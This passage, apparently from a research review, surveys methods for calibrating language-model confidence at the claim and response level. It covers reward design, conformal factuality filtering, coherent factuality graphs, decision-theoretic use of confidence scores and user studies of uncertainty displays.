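Judging responses by their final answer can reverse the pattern. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues tested models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. A response counted as correct if its final answer was correct, while GPT-5, given the right answer, judged the individual steps. The models rated their confidence in whole solutions under one prompt and in separate steps under another, so the two sets of figures come from different solutions. Both sets use a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into ranges.

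| Model | Response ECE | Claim ECE | Answers correct | Claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.431 | 0.130 | 54% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.453 | 0.132 | 54% | 89% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.440 | 0.294 | 53% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.632 | 0.456 | 29% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 0.164 | 0.210 | 53% | 77% |

For four of the five models, response confidence was much worse calibrated than claim confidence. One wrong step can make the final answer wrong even when most of the solution is true. If a solution had six independent steps, each as accurate as Gemini's claims, all six would be right only half the time.

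Gemini's claim ECE of 0.130 is also weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. Wu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the large models' claims barely varied with the models' stated confidence. A model that is nearly certain of everything has a calibration error close to its error rate, and Gemini's error rate is low for claims and high for answers. o4-mini was the exception. Its answers were no more accurate than Gemini's, but its confidence in them was far better calibrated than Gemini's and slightly better calibrated than its own confidence in claims.

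Averaging confidence over claims works poorly for this kind of task. Abbasli and colleagues found that a reasoning model's long working yields many intermediate claims with weakly calibrated confidence, and that averaging over all of them makes the result less informative about the final answer. They recommend extracting claims only from the part of the response that states the final answer.

### Training on the product or the minimum

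Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to state a confidence for each step of its final solution, without ever telling it which steps were right. For each practice problem, the training procedure combined the step confidences into one number p, using either the product or the minimum, and compared p with the outcome y, which was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward was

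2py − p² = y − (p − y)².

The first term on the right rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the squared error of the combined confidence. If the combined confidence is p and the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. The model therefore does best by making its combined confidence match the answer's probability of being correct.

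The formula comes from imagining readers with different tolerances for error. A reader with threshold t sees the answer only if p is at least t. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and withholding the answer scores 2t − 1. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives the reward above.

| Training | Response ECE | Claim ECE | Response AUROC | Claim AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
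| Before this training | 0.632 | 0.456 | 0.715 | 0.617 |
| On the product | 0.166 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.741 |
| On the minimum | 0.220 | 0.258 | 0.863 | 0.788 |

Both rules improved calibration at both levels, with the product working better for responses and the minimum for claims. Training the model to state a single confidence for the whole solution gave a response ECE of 0.177, so having it state confidence for each step did not make response-level calibration worse. With only 100 test problems, the difference of about 0.05 between the two rules could be partly due to chance, but there are good reasons to expect a difference.

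When response confidence is the product of the step confidences, ten steps at 0.80 give 0.11, which is reasonable for a solution that is probably wrong. With the minimum, the model has to rate at least one step 0.11 to reach the same figure. The product therefore makes it easier for the model to give a whole solution low confidence, because mild doubts about many steps compound. This probably explains the product's better response calibration.

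Training on the product of the step ratings also leaves the steps overconfident. Wu and colleagues note that wrong solutions usually contain several errors. In the product-trained model's output, 38.5% of answers and 49.7% of claims were correct. If all solutions had similar lengths and every claim in the correct ones was true, only about 18% of the claims in the wrong solutions were true, so a rating of 0.80 for each would be far too high. But lowering the ratings hardly changes the reward. The reward for a wrong answer is −p², where p is the product, so ten steps at 0.80 incur a penalty of about 0.01, and lowering all ten to 0.20 removes no more than that. If p were the lowest rating instead, the same change would reduce the penalty from 0.64 to 0.04.

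### Why final answers cannot fix claim confidences

Using the minimum also has a drawback, because steps rated above the lowest don't affect the reward. Suppose a ten-step solution has a 0.30 chance of reaching the right answer, and all the doubt is about the fourth step.

| Confidence in the ten steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 for the fourth step, 1.0 for the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
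| 0.30 for the seventh step, 1.0 for the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.89 for every step | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 for every step | 0.000006 | 0.30 |

Only row 1 describes the steps correctly. Training on the product gives rows 1, 2 and 3 the same reward, and training on the minimum does the same for rows 1, 2 and 4. Neither rule can penalise the model for identifying the seventh step as the error instead of the fourth, because neither depends on the order of the steps. More practice problems with known answers don't remove this ambiguity for a single solution.

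Across many solutions, final answers do carry some information about steps. If solutions that rely on a certain kind of guess fail more often, a model can learn to give such guesses low confidence, which would explain the rise in claim AUROC from 0.617 to as much as 0.788. Learning to classify items from labels on groups of them is called multiple instance learning. In the standard version, a group is positive if it contains at least one positive item, as a solution is wrong if it contains a wrong step. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) explains why a detector that does well at one level may not do well at the other. Once it has found one positive item in a group, mistakes about the others no longer affect the group's label. Conversely, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the items in every negative group can be right about 99% of those items and wrong about all of the groups.

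A second difficulty is that a step's truth is different from its effect on the final answer. A line that correctly points out an earlier mistake may still be a sign that the solution is failing. Wu and colleagues found this problem with the critic, a network used in training that estimates the chance of success as the model writes. The critic's estimate at the end of a solution gave the best response ECE on BeyondAIME, 0.061. Within a solution, however, the estimate fell when the working reached a contradiction, not at the earlier error that caused it, so they didn't use the critic for claims.

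Some researchers want confidence to measure the chance that the task succeeds, not whether a step is correct. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses an agent's eventual success on a long task as the target for its confidence. Lin and colleagues instead describe a convention for labelling steps, under which a step counts as successful only if the task can still succeed after it, so the outcome equals the product of the step labels. But nobody can observe these labels while the agent is working. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains step scores from final outcomes and labels everything written up to a step, on the grounds that later steps inherit earlier errors and have no clear correctness of their own.

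The alternative is to label the claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence for each, and checked every claim against search results. They first tried adding up the claims' Brier terms into one reward for the whole response. When they trained the model on accuracy and calibration together, it gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. Rewarding calibration alone didn't make confidence better at ranking true claims above false ones. AUROC on FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts, went from 0.605 to 0.602. Liu and Wang explain that the sampled responses contain different claims, so differences in the total mostly reflect which response had more true claims, which obscures the effect of well-judged confidence.

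They then built pairs of responses with the same claims, one with the model's original confidences and one with confidences corrected to fit the labels, and trained the model to prefer the corrected version. This raised the AUROC to 0.648, and a final stage that rewarded only accuracy raised it to 0.667. Calibration improved less. The ECE on FactBench was 0.157 before the paired training, 0.159 after it and 0.136 at the end. On biographies, the finished model's ECE was worse than the original Llama's (0.189 against 0.124), although its claims were much more accurate (66% against 46%).

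## Guarantees for a whole response built from claim scores

Aggregation rules estimate how far to trust a response without changing it. A system can instead choose a target probability that every remaining claim is true, then delete doubtful claims until the response reaches that target. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled past cases to set a cut-off with a known success rate.

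### Setting the threshold

The method needs calibration responses, which answer prompts like those the system will face and whose claims a checker has labelled true or false. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits each calibration response into claims, and a scoring method gives every claim a score.
2. For each response, the system records the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if no claim is false. Deleting every claim at or below the recorded score would leave only true ones.
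3. The system sorts the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank (n + 1) × target, rounded up.
4. In each new response, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold. A language model then joins the remaining claims into prose.

Suppose nine calibration responses have recorded scores of 0, 0.30, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.83 and 0.95, and the target is 80%. The rank is (9 + 1) × 0.80 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.83. In Ilse Varnholt's biography, this threshold removes the year of death, rated 0.50, and keeps the other four claims.

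The new response also has a highest-scoring false claim, although nobody knows which one it is. If the new response and the nine others come from the same source in random order, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is no higher than 0.83 and the filter removes every false claim.

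| Target | Rank | Threshold | What is left of Varnholt's biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.55 | Four claims |
| 80% | 8 | 0.83 | Four claims |
| 90% | 9 | 0.95 | Her profession |
| 95% | 10 | None | Nothing |

Nine calibration responses are too few for a 95% target, because the rule requires a tenth score. That target needs at least 19 responses, and a 99% target needs at least 99. When no recorded scores are tied, the success rate exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method doesn't delete far more claims than necessary to meet the target.

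### Why the scores need not be calibrated

The method uses only the order of the scores. Squaring every score would lower the threshold from 0.83 to 0.69, and the same claims would survive. Even random scores satisfy the guarantee, and Mohri and Hashimoto include them as a baseline. But when scores are poor and false claims often outrank true ones, the threshold has to be high, and many true claims are removed.

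Correlation between claims within a response does not invalidate the guarantee, because each calibration response contributes a single number, regardless of how many claims it contains or how its errors are related. Suppose a model confuses two botanists and gets most of a biography wrong. The system records only the highest score among the false claims, and the threshold reflects how often such biographies occur. The system never multiplies claim probabilities, so it doesn't need to assume that claims are independent.

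The proof requires whole responses to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Correlation between responses can violate this condition. For example, a calibration set with 100 biographies of the same five people would provide little information about biographies of a sixth person.

The filter gives every response the same confidence, 0.80, and changes the text to fit it. This confidence can be calibrated at the response level, but like any constant forecast, it doesn't help a reader tell error-free responses from the rest.

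### How much text is lost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets: biographies, questions people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They scored each claim by how many of five new responses supported it. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. The figures below are approximate.

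| Task | Error-free before filtering | Error-free after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Google questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Mathematics | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The averages combine very different outcomes. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the filter kept the claims about his career but removed details such as his date of birth. It removed every claim from a biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the system suggested using a search engine instead. Filtering can also remove obvious facts. In an example from Liu and Wu with a 90% target, filtering a biography of Henry Cavill kept his birthplace but removed the claims that he is British and that he is an actor.

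The guarantee counts an empty response as a success. If 80% of filtered responses pass and 30% are empty, then 50 of every 70 non-empty responses, or 71%, are free of errors. Anyone who quotes the guarantee for a system should therefore also report how often the system returns an empty response.

Mohri and Hashimoto also derive a guarantee that at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims are true. They tried fractions of 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for Google questions and 0.8 for mathematics. Allowing some errors meant that the filter removed fewer claims, but they describe the gains as small.

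### What the 80% averages over

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as over prompts, so a system that calibrates once and keeps its threshold may succeed less often than the target. With nine calibration responses and an 80% target, there is a 20% chance of getting a threshold that succeeds less than 70% of the time. With 100 responses, that chance is about 1%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 0.09.

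The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. If a language model labels the calibration claims, the 80% is how often that model would find no error. If users start asking about different subjects, the new responses are no longer exchangeable with the calibration responses, and the guarantee may fail.

The 80% target is an average over prompts, so even with perfect labels and a large calibration set, it is not the probability that a particular response is free of errors. If prompts about famous and obscure people were equally common, the filter could meet the target by succeeding for 95% of the famous people and 65% of the obscure ones.

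Liu and Wu compared the success rate with the target for the biographies in their multicalibration study, using targets from 50% to 90%. The two were close over all biographies, but within groups of people the average gap reached about 0.1 in some tests.

They set thresholds in two ways. The first used the single threshold described above. The second used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average, to predict a threshold for each biography from its own claim scores. They stretched or compressed each list of scores to 25 values because the biographies differed in length.

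They then added group information to both methods. They patched the single threshold, as they had patched claim confidences, but each patch gave a group a new threshold calculated from its own recorded scores. For the predicted threshold, they added group membership as another input. The table shows the average gap at a 90% target before and after this change, for the five groups that improved most and the five that worsened most.

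| Model and method | Improved most | Worsened most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, single threshold | 0.033 to 0.018 | 0.023 to 0.029 |
| Llama, predicted threshold | 0.058 to 0.019 | 0.018 to 0.027 |
| Mistral, single threshold | 0.036 to 0.021 | 0.016 to 0.023 |
| Mistral, predicted threshold | 0.073 to 0.017 | 0.020 to 0.030 |

For both models, the five groups that improved most with the predicted threshold all consisted of people with few Wikidata properties. Claim confidences had also been worst calibrated for such people. Adding group information hardly changed the number of claims kept per biography.

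The smaller gaps in the table may be mostly noise. The smallest groups had about 85 test biographies, and in a group of that size, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 0.03 at a 90% target. The gaps of 0.06 to 0.07 for people with few properties are harder to explain by chance.

Group information helped less with whole-response guarantees than with claim calibration, probably because the method has far less data. The Llama biographies contained 206,620 claims but provided only 8,541 observations for a whole-response guarantee. In Liu and Wu's smaller study of 683 people, group information did not improve the whole-response guarantee.

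### Letting the probability vary

No method can guarantee the same success rate for every individual prompt without strong assumptions about the data. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) instead guarantee it for each group in a chosen set. They tested this on biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, grouping the subjects by Wikipedia page views. The success rate varied with the subject's popularity when every group had the same threshold. Thresholds that depended on page views kept the rate close to the target in every group by retaining more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

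In these tests, a biography counted as a success if it had at most three false claims. Meeting a stricter standard would have meant removing too much text or setting a very low target, because the scores did not separate true claims from false ones well enough.

Cherian and colleagues' system can also fix roughly how much text to keep and report the probability that goes with it, instead of having the user fix the probability and accept whatever text remains. In their example, a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it.

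The system estimates the probability for each prompt from one part of the labelled data and sets the thresholds on another. The reported probabilities must then be calibrated, so that among responses with reported probabilities between 70% and 80%, for example, the share without errors equals the average reported probability. This is response-level calibration under the all-true reading, applied to the filtered text. Readers can use the reported probability, unlike the fixed 80%, to judge which responses deserve more trust.

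In tests on about 4,300 health questions, the target was to keep at least 70% of the claims, and the system met it for most responses. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured success rates. The drawback is that users can't choose a particular level of safety, so someone who needs 90% must accept a shorter answer or no answer.

Better scores reduce this conflict. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores: agreement with new responses, two kinds of self-rating, and the claim's position in the response. They learned the weights by gradient descent, adjusting them in small steps so that more claims survived the filter. Changing the weights also changes the threshold, so they derived a formula for that change. At a fixed 90% guarantee, the combined score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for agreement with new responses alone. They used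 separate data for the final calibration, which kept the guarantee valid.

Even with the better score, filtering removed most of the text, though the labels may be partly responsible. GPT-3.5-Turbo marked a claim as true only if a reference answer supported it, and language models had written many of the reference answers. Correct claims missing from those answers would be marked false, which would raise the thresholds.

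### Steps that rest on other steps

Deleting a step from a calculation can leave later steps without support, which rarely happens when a claim is deleted from a biography. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a bus with 84 passengers, where the ratio of men to women is 5 to 9 and 20 women get off. Ordinary filtering kept the step that divides 84 by 14 but deleted the one that explains where 14 comes from, so a reader could not follow the argument even though every remaining step was true.

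A solution is coherently factual if each step follows from the steps before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. A true conclusion with a missing premise fails this test, and so does a step that follows correctly from a false premise.

To enforce the standard, they use a deducibility graph, in which an arrow runs from one step to another that relies on it. GPT-4o draws the graph from the list of steps. The graph doesn't show which steps are true, only which ones need to stay together. Filtering then works as follows:

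1. The system gives each step a risk score, which is high if few new responses contain that step.
2. At each possible cut-off, it keeps the steps whose risk is low enough, then deletes any step that relies, directly or indirectly, on a missing one. This produces a series of partial solutions, from empty to complete.
3. For each calibration problem, it records the risk at which a partial solution first stops being coherently factual.
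4. It sets the cut-off from these recorded risks with the same rank rule as before, and applies it to new solutions.

One doubtful early step can now remove everything after it. To reduce this problem, Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested a weighted score, which averages a step's own risk with the median risk of the steps that rely on it. Suppose the steps of the bus problem have these risks:

| Step | Own risk | Weighted risk |
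|---|---|---|
| The ratio has 5 + 9 = 14 parts | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Each part is 84 / 14 = 6 passengers | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| There are 9 × 6 = 54 women | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 54 − 20 = 34 women remain | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At a cut-off of 0.30, ordinary filtering deletes the first step and keeps the other three. The graph rule with the same scores deletes all four, because the last three rely on the first. Using the weighted scores keeps all four. New responses may have left out the first step because it was too obvious to state, and the low risk of the later steps suggests that it is sound.

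The success rate is guaranteed to reach the target however bad the graph is, as long as the labels correctly say which partial solutions are coherently factual. A bad graph only causes more text to be removed. But labelling every partial solution is slow, so for calibration annotators judged each step once, assuming that the steps it relied on were true. This shortcut does depend on the graph, so annotators also checked it by judging the filtered solutions directly. On the mathematics problems, the success rates stayed within the theoretical limits.

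These tests used GPT-4's solutions to 50 problems from the MATH dataset. The graph method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the steps, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of the steps. Ordinary filtering missed its targets under the stricter standard. Treating every solution as a simple chain, in which each step relies on the one before, kept fewer steps for most targets. Using ordinary filtering first and then applying the graph produced coherent solutions, but it overshot the target and so deleted more steps than necessary.

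Coherent solutions were also easier to check. When GPT-4o looked for errors in filtered solutions, it wrongly reported errors in 17% of those from the graph method and 32% of those from ordinary filtering. It missed errors in 2% and 5%, respectively. GPT-4's original solutions had an error rate of 28%. When the model completed solutions filtered at a 90% target, the rate fell to 11% with the graph method and 17% with ordinary filtering. The size of these differences is uncertain because there were so few problems.

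The method depends on the material being structured as premises and conclusions. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because facts about a person's life are not usually deduced from one another. GPT-4o also did poorly at drawing graphs for solutions with many steps. Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, produced a graph that met the formal requirements for only four of the ten solutions checked, while GPT-4o did so for all ten.

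### Replacing a faulty step

Filtering can only remove steps from a solution, not correct them. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends coherent factuality to scientific text that a model corrects as it writes. The system checks each new step against fixed rules, such as conservation of energy and consistent units, and uses a language model to judge whether the step follows from the earlier ones. If a step fails, the system keeps the steps that passed and has the model write a different continuation from there. In the paper's example, a solution about an object on a slope wrongly states that the normal force does work, and the system replaces that step before later ones build on it.

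On PhyX, a set of physics problems with diagrams, Mo and colleagues report that 91.7% of the system's output was scientifically valid, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4 without the checks. The system's main base model was Doubao, so the checks may not account for the whole difference. Final-answer accuracy improved less, from 45.8% to 50.1%. Valid steps can stop short of the answer or establish something else, and the standard doesn't require them to solve the problem.

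Rewriting also makes the conformal guarantee harder to establish. A threshold calibrated on ordinary responses carries no guarantee for rewritten ones, because the two are not exchangeable. Mo and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the same fixed procedure builds the graph for every response. That argument covers the graph, but the guarantee also requires the calibration responses to have gone through the same checks and rewrites as the new ones.

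## Which confidence a decision needs

Guaranteeing that every claim in a biography is true can require deleting half the text. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim would cause. One way to decide is to assign a loss to each outcome and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The form of the loss function determines which confidence the decision needs.

Suppose that each false claim does its own separate harm. A company might copy facts from a response into a database, for example, and later pay to correct each wrong one. If claim i is true with probability qᵢ and costs cᵢ when it is false, then

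expected cost = c₁(1 − q₁) + … + cₙ(1 − qₙ).

Like the expected fraction true, this cost doesn't depend on how the claims are related, so claim probabilities are enough to calculate it. But they have to be right for the particular response, which calibration over a pool of claims doesn't ensure. In the earlier biography example, the claim confidences were calibrated over the pool, but they implied one error in each biography of a well-known person, where there were none, and three in each biography of an obscure person, where there were four on average.

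Other harms don't add up in this way. If one error is enough to ruin a printed leaflet, and a ruined leaflet costs C, then

expected cost = C × (1 − P(all true)).

Claim probabilities give only a range for this loss. For example, ten claims that each have a 0.95 probability of being true can lead to different losses depending on whether they are independent or follow the earlier shared-cause model, in which most errors come from describing the wrong person.

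| Cost of errors | Independent claims | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each false claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 if any claim is false | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 if four or more claims are false | 0.1 | 6.4 |

Suppose that a full review costs 3 and corrects every error. If each false claim costs 1, the review is never worthwhile. If a response with at least one error costs 10, however many errors it has, the review is worthwhile for independent claims but not for claims with a shared cause. If only a very bad response does damage, the review is worthwhile for claims with a shared cause but not for independent claims. The claims have the same probabilities in both columns, so better claim calibration can't show which responses to review.

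An editor who doesn't know the correlation can still use the Fréchet bounds, which put the probability that every claim is true between 0.50 and 0.95. The expected cost of a ruined leaflet is therefore between 0.5 and 5, so a review is worth buying at 0.4 but not at 6. To decide on a review costing 3, the editor needs data on how often whole responses are free of errors.

When the editor checks claims one at a time, correlation between errors can matter even if the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each error. Suppose the first claim checked is false. The expected number of errors among the other nine is 0.45 if errors are independent and about 3 if they share a cause, so the editor has much reason to keep checking only in the second case.

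Some decisions about whole responses need only claim probabilities. Suppose an editor has time to review one of two responses, and every false claim does equal harm. A response with 20 claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, has one expected error, while a response with five claims at 0.85 has 0.75. The editor should review the longer response, although its mean confidence is higher.

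### Deleting, checking and hedging single claims

When costs add up, a system can decide about each claim separately, and this is the main argument for claim scores. Let a true claim be worth b to the reader and a false one cost h. Keeping a claim with probability p is worth pb − (1 − p)h on average, which is positive when

p > h / (b + h).

If a false claim does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold for keeping a claim is 0.80. In Ilse Varnholt's biography, only the year of death, rated 0.50, falls below it. This rule needs calibrated confidences, since a claim rated 0.85 whose real probability is 0.70 would stay in the text and do more harm than good. A system that removes the most doubtful half of the claims only needs to rank them well.

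Bouchard and colleagues tested that kind of removal on ten combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy rose in all ten. With Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. Out of every 100 claims, about 72 were true before filtering, and the 50 that remained included about 45 true ones. The filter therefore removed about 23 false claims and 27 true ones, which is an improvement only if a false claim does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a true one does good.

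Liu and Wang built a similar trade-off into the final, accuracy-only stage of their claim-level training method, CURE. Each claim adds z − ε to the reward, where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. They set ε to 0.6, so a true claim adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6. Stating a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is above 0.6. When they raised ε to 1.0, a true claim added nothing, and the model became cautious and left out more facts.

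With ε at 0.6, 84% of the trained Llama model's claims on FactBench were true, compared with 77% for a rival method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance but ignores confidence. On LongFact the figures were 90% and 79%. The user can then set a confidence threshold, and the system drops every claim below it, writes the rest up as prose and prints the confidence next to each claim. Raising the threshold makes the answer more accurate but lowers recall, the share of a reference list of facts that the answer includes.

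A confidence threshold gives fairly coarse control over which claims are kept. CURE's AUROC of 0.667 on FactBench means that a stricter threshold also removes many true claims. Its ECE is 0.136, so claims just above a threshold of 0.80 aren't reliably 80% likely to be true.

A system can also make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) gives the example of changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". If the person was living outside France, the precise version entails the vague one, so the vague one is at least as probable. The reader loses detail but still learns that the person moved abroad and roughly when.

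Claim scores are a poor guide when the harm comes from the response as a whole. If any error ruins a leaflet, the harm from adding a doubtful claim depends on whether the other claims are correct, because another error does no further damage to a leaflet that is already wrong. Claim scores also take more computation. Abbasli and colleagues estimate that their method needs about six model calls per question, compared with one for a stated confidence in the whole answer.

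### Answering, choosing and escalating

Some decisions apply only to the whole response, such as whether to answer or abstain, which of several drafts to choose, or whether to pass a case to a person. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) shows that a single score can help with such decisions on reasoning problems and AI agent tasks, where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Dropping the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points on average, and it helped in all 36 test settings.

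The largest gain was on AppWorld, a set of agent tasks, where Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. If every dropped attempt had failed, the rate would have risen to 89.4%, so nearly all of them were failures. A system could retry the dropped attempts or send them to a person. The most confident tenth of attempts succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90% when attempts were ranked by the model's stated confidence and 87% when they were ranked by agreement among ten samples.

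Long factual answers are harder to treat this way because they are rarely all right or all wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores separate passages of a response, objects that a single score forces an all-or-nothing decision. If the five claims in Varnholt's biography are independent, it has a 0.38 chance of being free of errors. An editor who withheld it would lose four claims rated 0.90 or higher because of one doubtful date.

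Different response scores can favour different drafts. Suppose one draft has five independent claims, each with a confidence of 0.95, and another has 20, each with a confidence of 0.97.

| | Five claims at 0.95 | Twenty claims at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fraction true | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| All-true probability | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Expected true claims | 4.75 | 19.4 |
| Expected false claims | 0.25 | 0.6 |

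The longer draft is better for a reader who wants information and can tolerate an occasional error, while the shorter one is safer for a leaflet that must contain no errors. A system that always picks the draft most likely to be entirely true will tend to pick short, uninformative ones.

Abbasli and colleagues recommend using a quick response-level score to flag suspicious answers and running the slower claim-by-claim analysis only on those. That analysis can help a reviewer find the claims to check. The screening score has to suit how serious errors would be. If even one error matters, the lowest claim score or an estimate of the probability that every claim is true is a better screen than the mean claim score.

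### A mixed result for claim scores

Abbasli and colleagues also compared their claim scores with response scores. They calculated the response scores by applying temperature scaling to the likelihood of the whole answer. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number fitted on separate data. The table gives their results for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions.

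| Dataset and method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, claim scores | 0.006 | 0.623 |
| TriviaQA, temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.765 |
| TruthfulQA, claim scores | 0.412 | 0.370 |
| TruthfulQA, temperature scaling | 0.118 | 0.408 |

On TriviaQA the claim scores were much better calibrated but worse at ranking. On TruthfulQA their calibration error was more than three times that of temperature scaling. The two methods aren't directly comparable, because temperature scaling scores whole answers rather than individual claims. The claim scores also came entirely from agreement between samples on TriviaQA, but entirely from GPT-4o's ratings of its own claims on TruthfulQA.

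Abbasli and colleagues attribute the TruthfulQA result to samples agreeing on the same confident mistakes. But the score for GPT-4o on that dataset did not use agreement between samples. Their explanation also conflicts with the AURC of 0.002 they report for these claims. AURC is the average error rate as a system accepts more items, starting with the most confident. Because the ranking was worse than chance, a value that low means almost every claim counted as correct. The large ECE would then come from underconfidence rather than the overconfidence their explanation implies.

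The result is therefore weak evidence about whether it is better to score claims or responses. The general warning about misconceptions still holds, because a model that has learned a myth as fact will give it high confidence either way. Abbasli and colleagues recommend outside evidence or cross-examination for such questions.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Claim and response calibration both compare a number with the truth of the text. Band and colleagues instead compare the truth with what readers come to believe. Earlier work had used the term "linguistic calibration" for replies that make a single claim, and they extended it to long text by bringing in a reader:

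1. A user gives the model a prompt, and the model writes a text z.
2. Later, the reader faces a related question x, whose correct answer is y.
3. Using the text, the reader gives each possible answer a probability. Write f(x, z)ₐ for the probability given to answer a.

In one version of the definition, the model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if

P(y = a | f(x, z)ₐ = β) = β for every answer a and every β from 0 to 1.

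Readers with calibrated forecasts can correctly calculate the average loss from acting on them, so Band and colleagues treat calibration as a substitute for measuring the results of real decisions.

The standard can cover both of the other kinds of calibration, depending on the questions asked. Asking whether each claim is true tests claim-level confidence, and asking whether the text contains any error tests response-level confidence under the all-true reading. The standard can also detect texts that mislead without making a false claim. For example, a reader of the biography that merged the football figure Dick Hanley with a swimmer, if asked how old Hanley was when he died, would subtract one date from the other and confidently give the wrong age.

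To teach Llama 2 7B to state its confidence, Band and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt and had another model summarise them in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples gave one answer and 5% another, the summary would include those confidence levels in words or numbers. They then trained Llama to write paragraphs like these.

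The reinforcement learning stage then rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability that a reader gave to the correct answer. This reward favours calibrated confidence. Suppose one of two answers has a 0.60 chance of being right. A text that leads the reader to give that answer a probability of 0.60 gets an average reward of −0.67, while one that leads the reader to 0.95 gets −1.23. A small model acted as the reader during training because human readers would have been too slow and expensive. It listed the answers a paragraph suggested and gave each a probability.

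The better calibration carried over to science questions, biomedical questions and biographies, none of which were part of the training. The biographies also had a higher share of true claims than those from a model trained only for factual accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this to less precise claims, so part of the gain may have come from giving less detail.

Readers in these tests were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer. Real readers combine a text with their own knowledge, and two people may interpret the same words differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) addresses these differences in interpretation by representing a phrase such as "probably" as a beta distribution over probabilities instead of a single number. Its method rewrites a finished answer so that the wording matches a separate estimate of confidence. The result can be no better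 than that estimate, and the most reliable estimate tested requires sampling many answers.

### What people do with confidence displays

Well-calibrated scores help only if people use them well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for either the whole response, each reasoning step or each word.

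None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The group without uncertainty information got 65.7% of the questions right, compared with 61.7% to 64.8% for the others. Word-level highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for reasoning steps, the closest of the three displays to claim scores, made people check less, reducing link clicks from 0.56 to 0.32 per question and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25.

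More detailed scores therefore didn't make people more careful, but the level of detail may not be the only cause of this result. The whole-response score was shown as a bar, the step scores as a diagram and the word scores as coloured backgrounds, and each kind of score came from a different method. The researchers also didn't adjust the scores. Unadjusted scores are often overconfident, and better ones might have helped more.

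People also seem to like displays that hide doubtful claims. Do and Geyer had 148 people answer questions using AI responses. People trusted the responses more when doubtful content was removed or made vaguer than when it was highlighted, and they rated answer quality about the same. But human annotators had decided which claims were doubtful, and the researchers had corrected the vague versions by hand. A real system would sometimes hide true claims and leave false ones in place, and the extra trust would then be a disadvantage. In a separate study, *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), people preferred and trusted responses with every phrase coloured by its factuality score, and found them easier to check than plain text.

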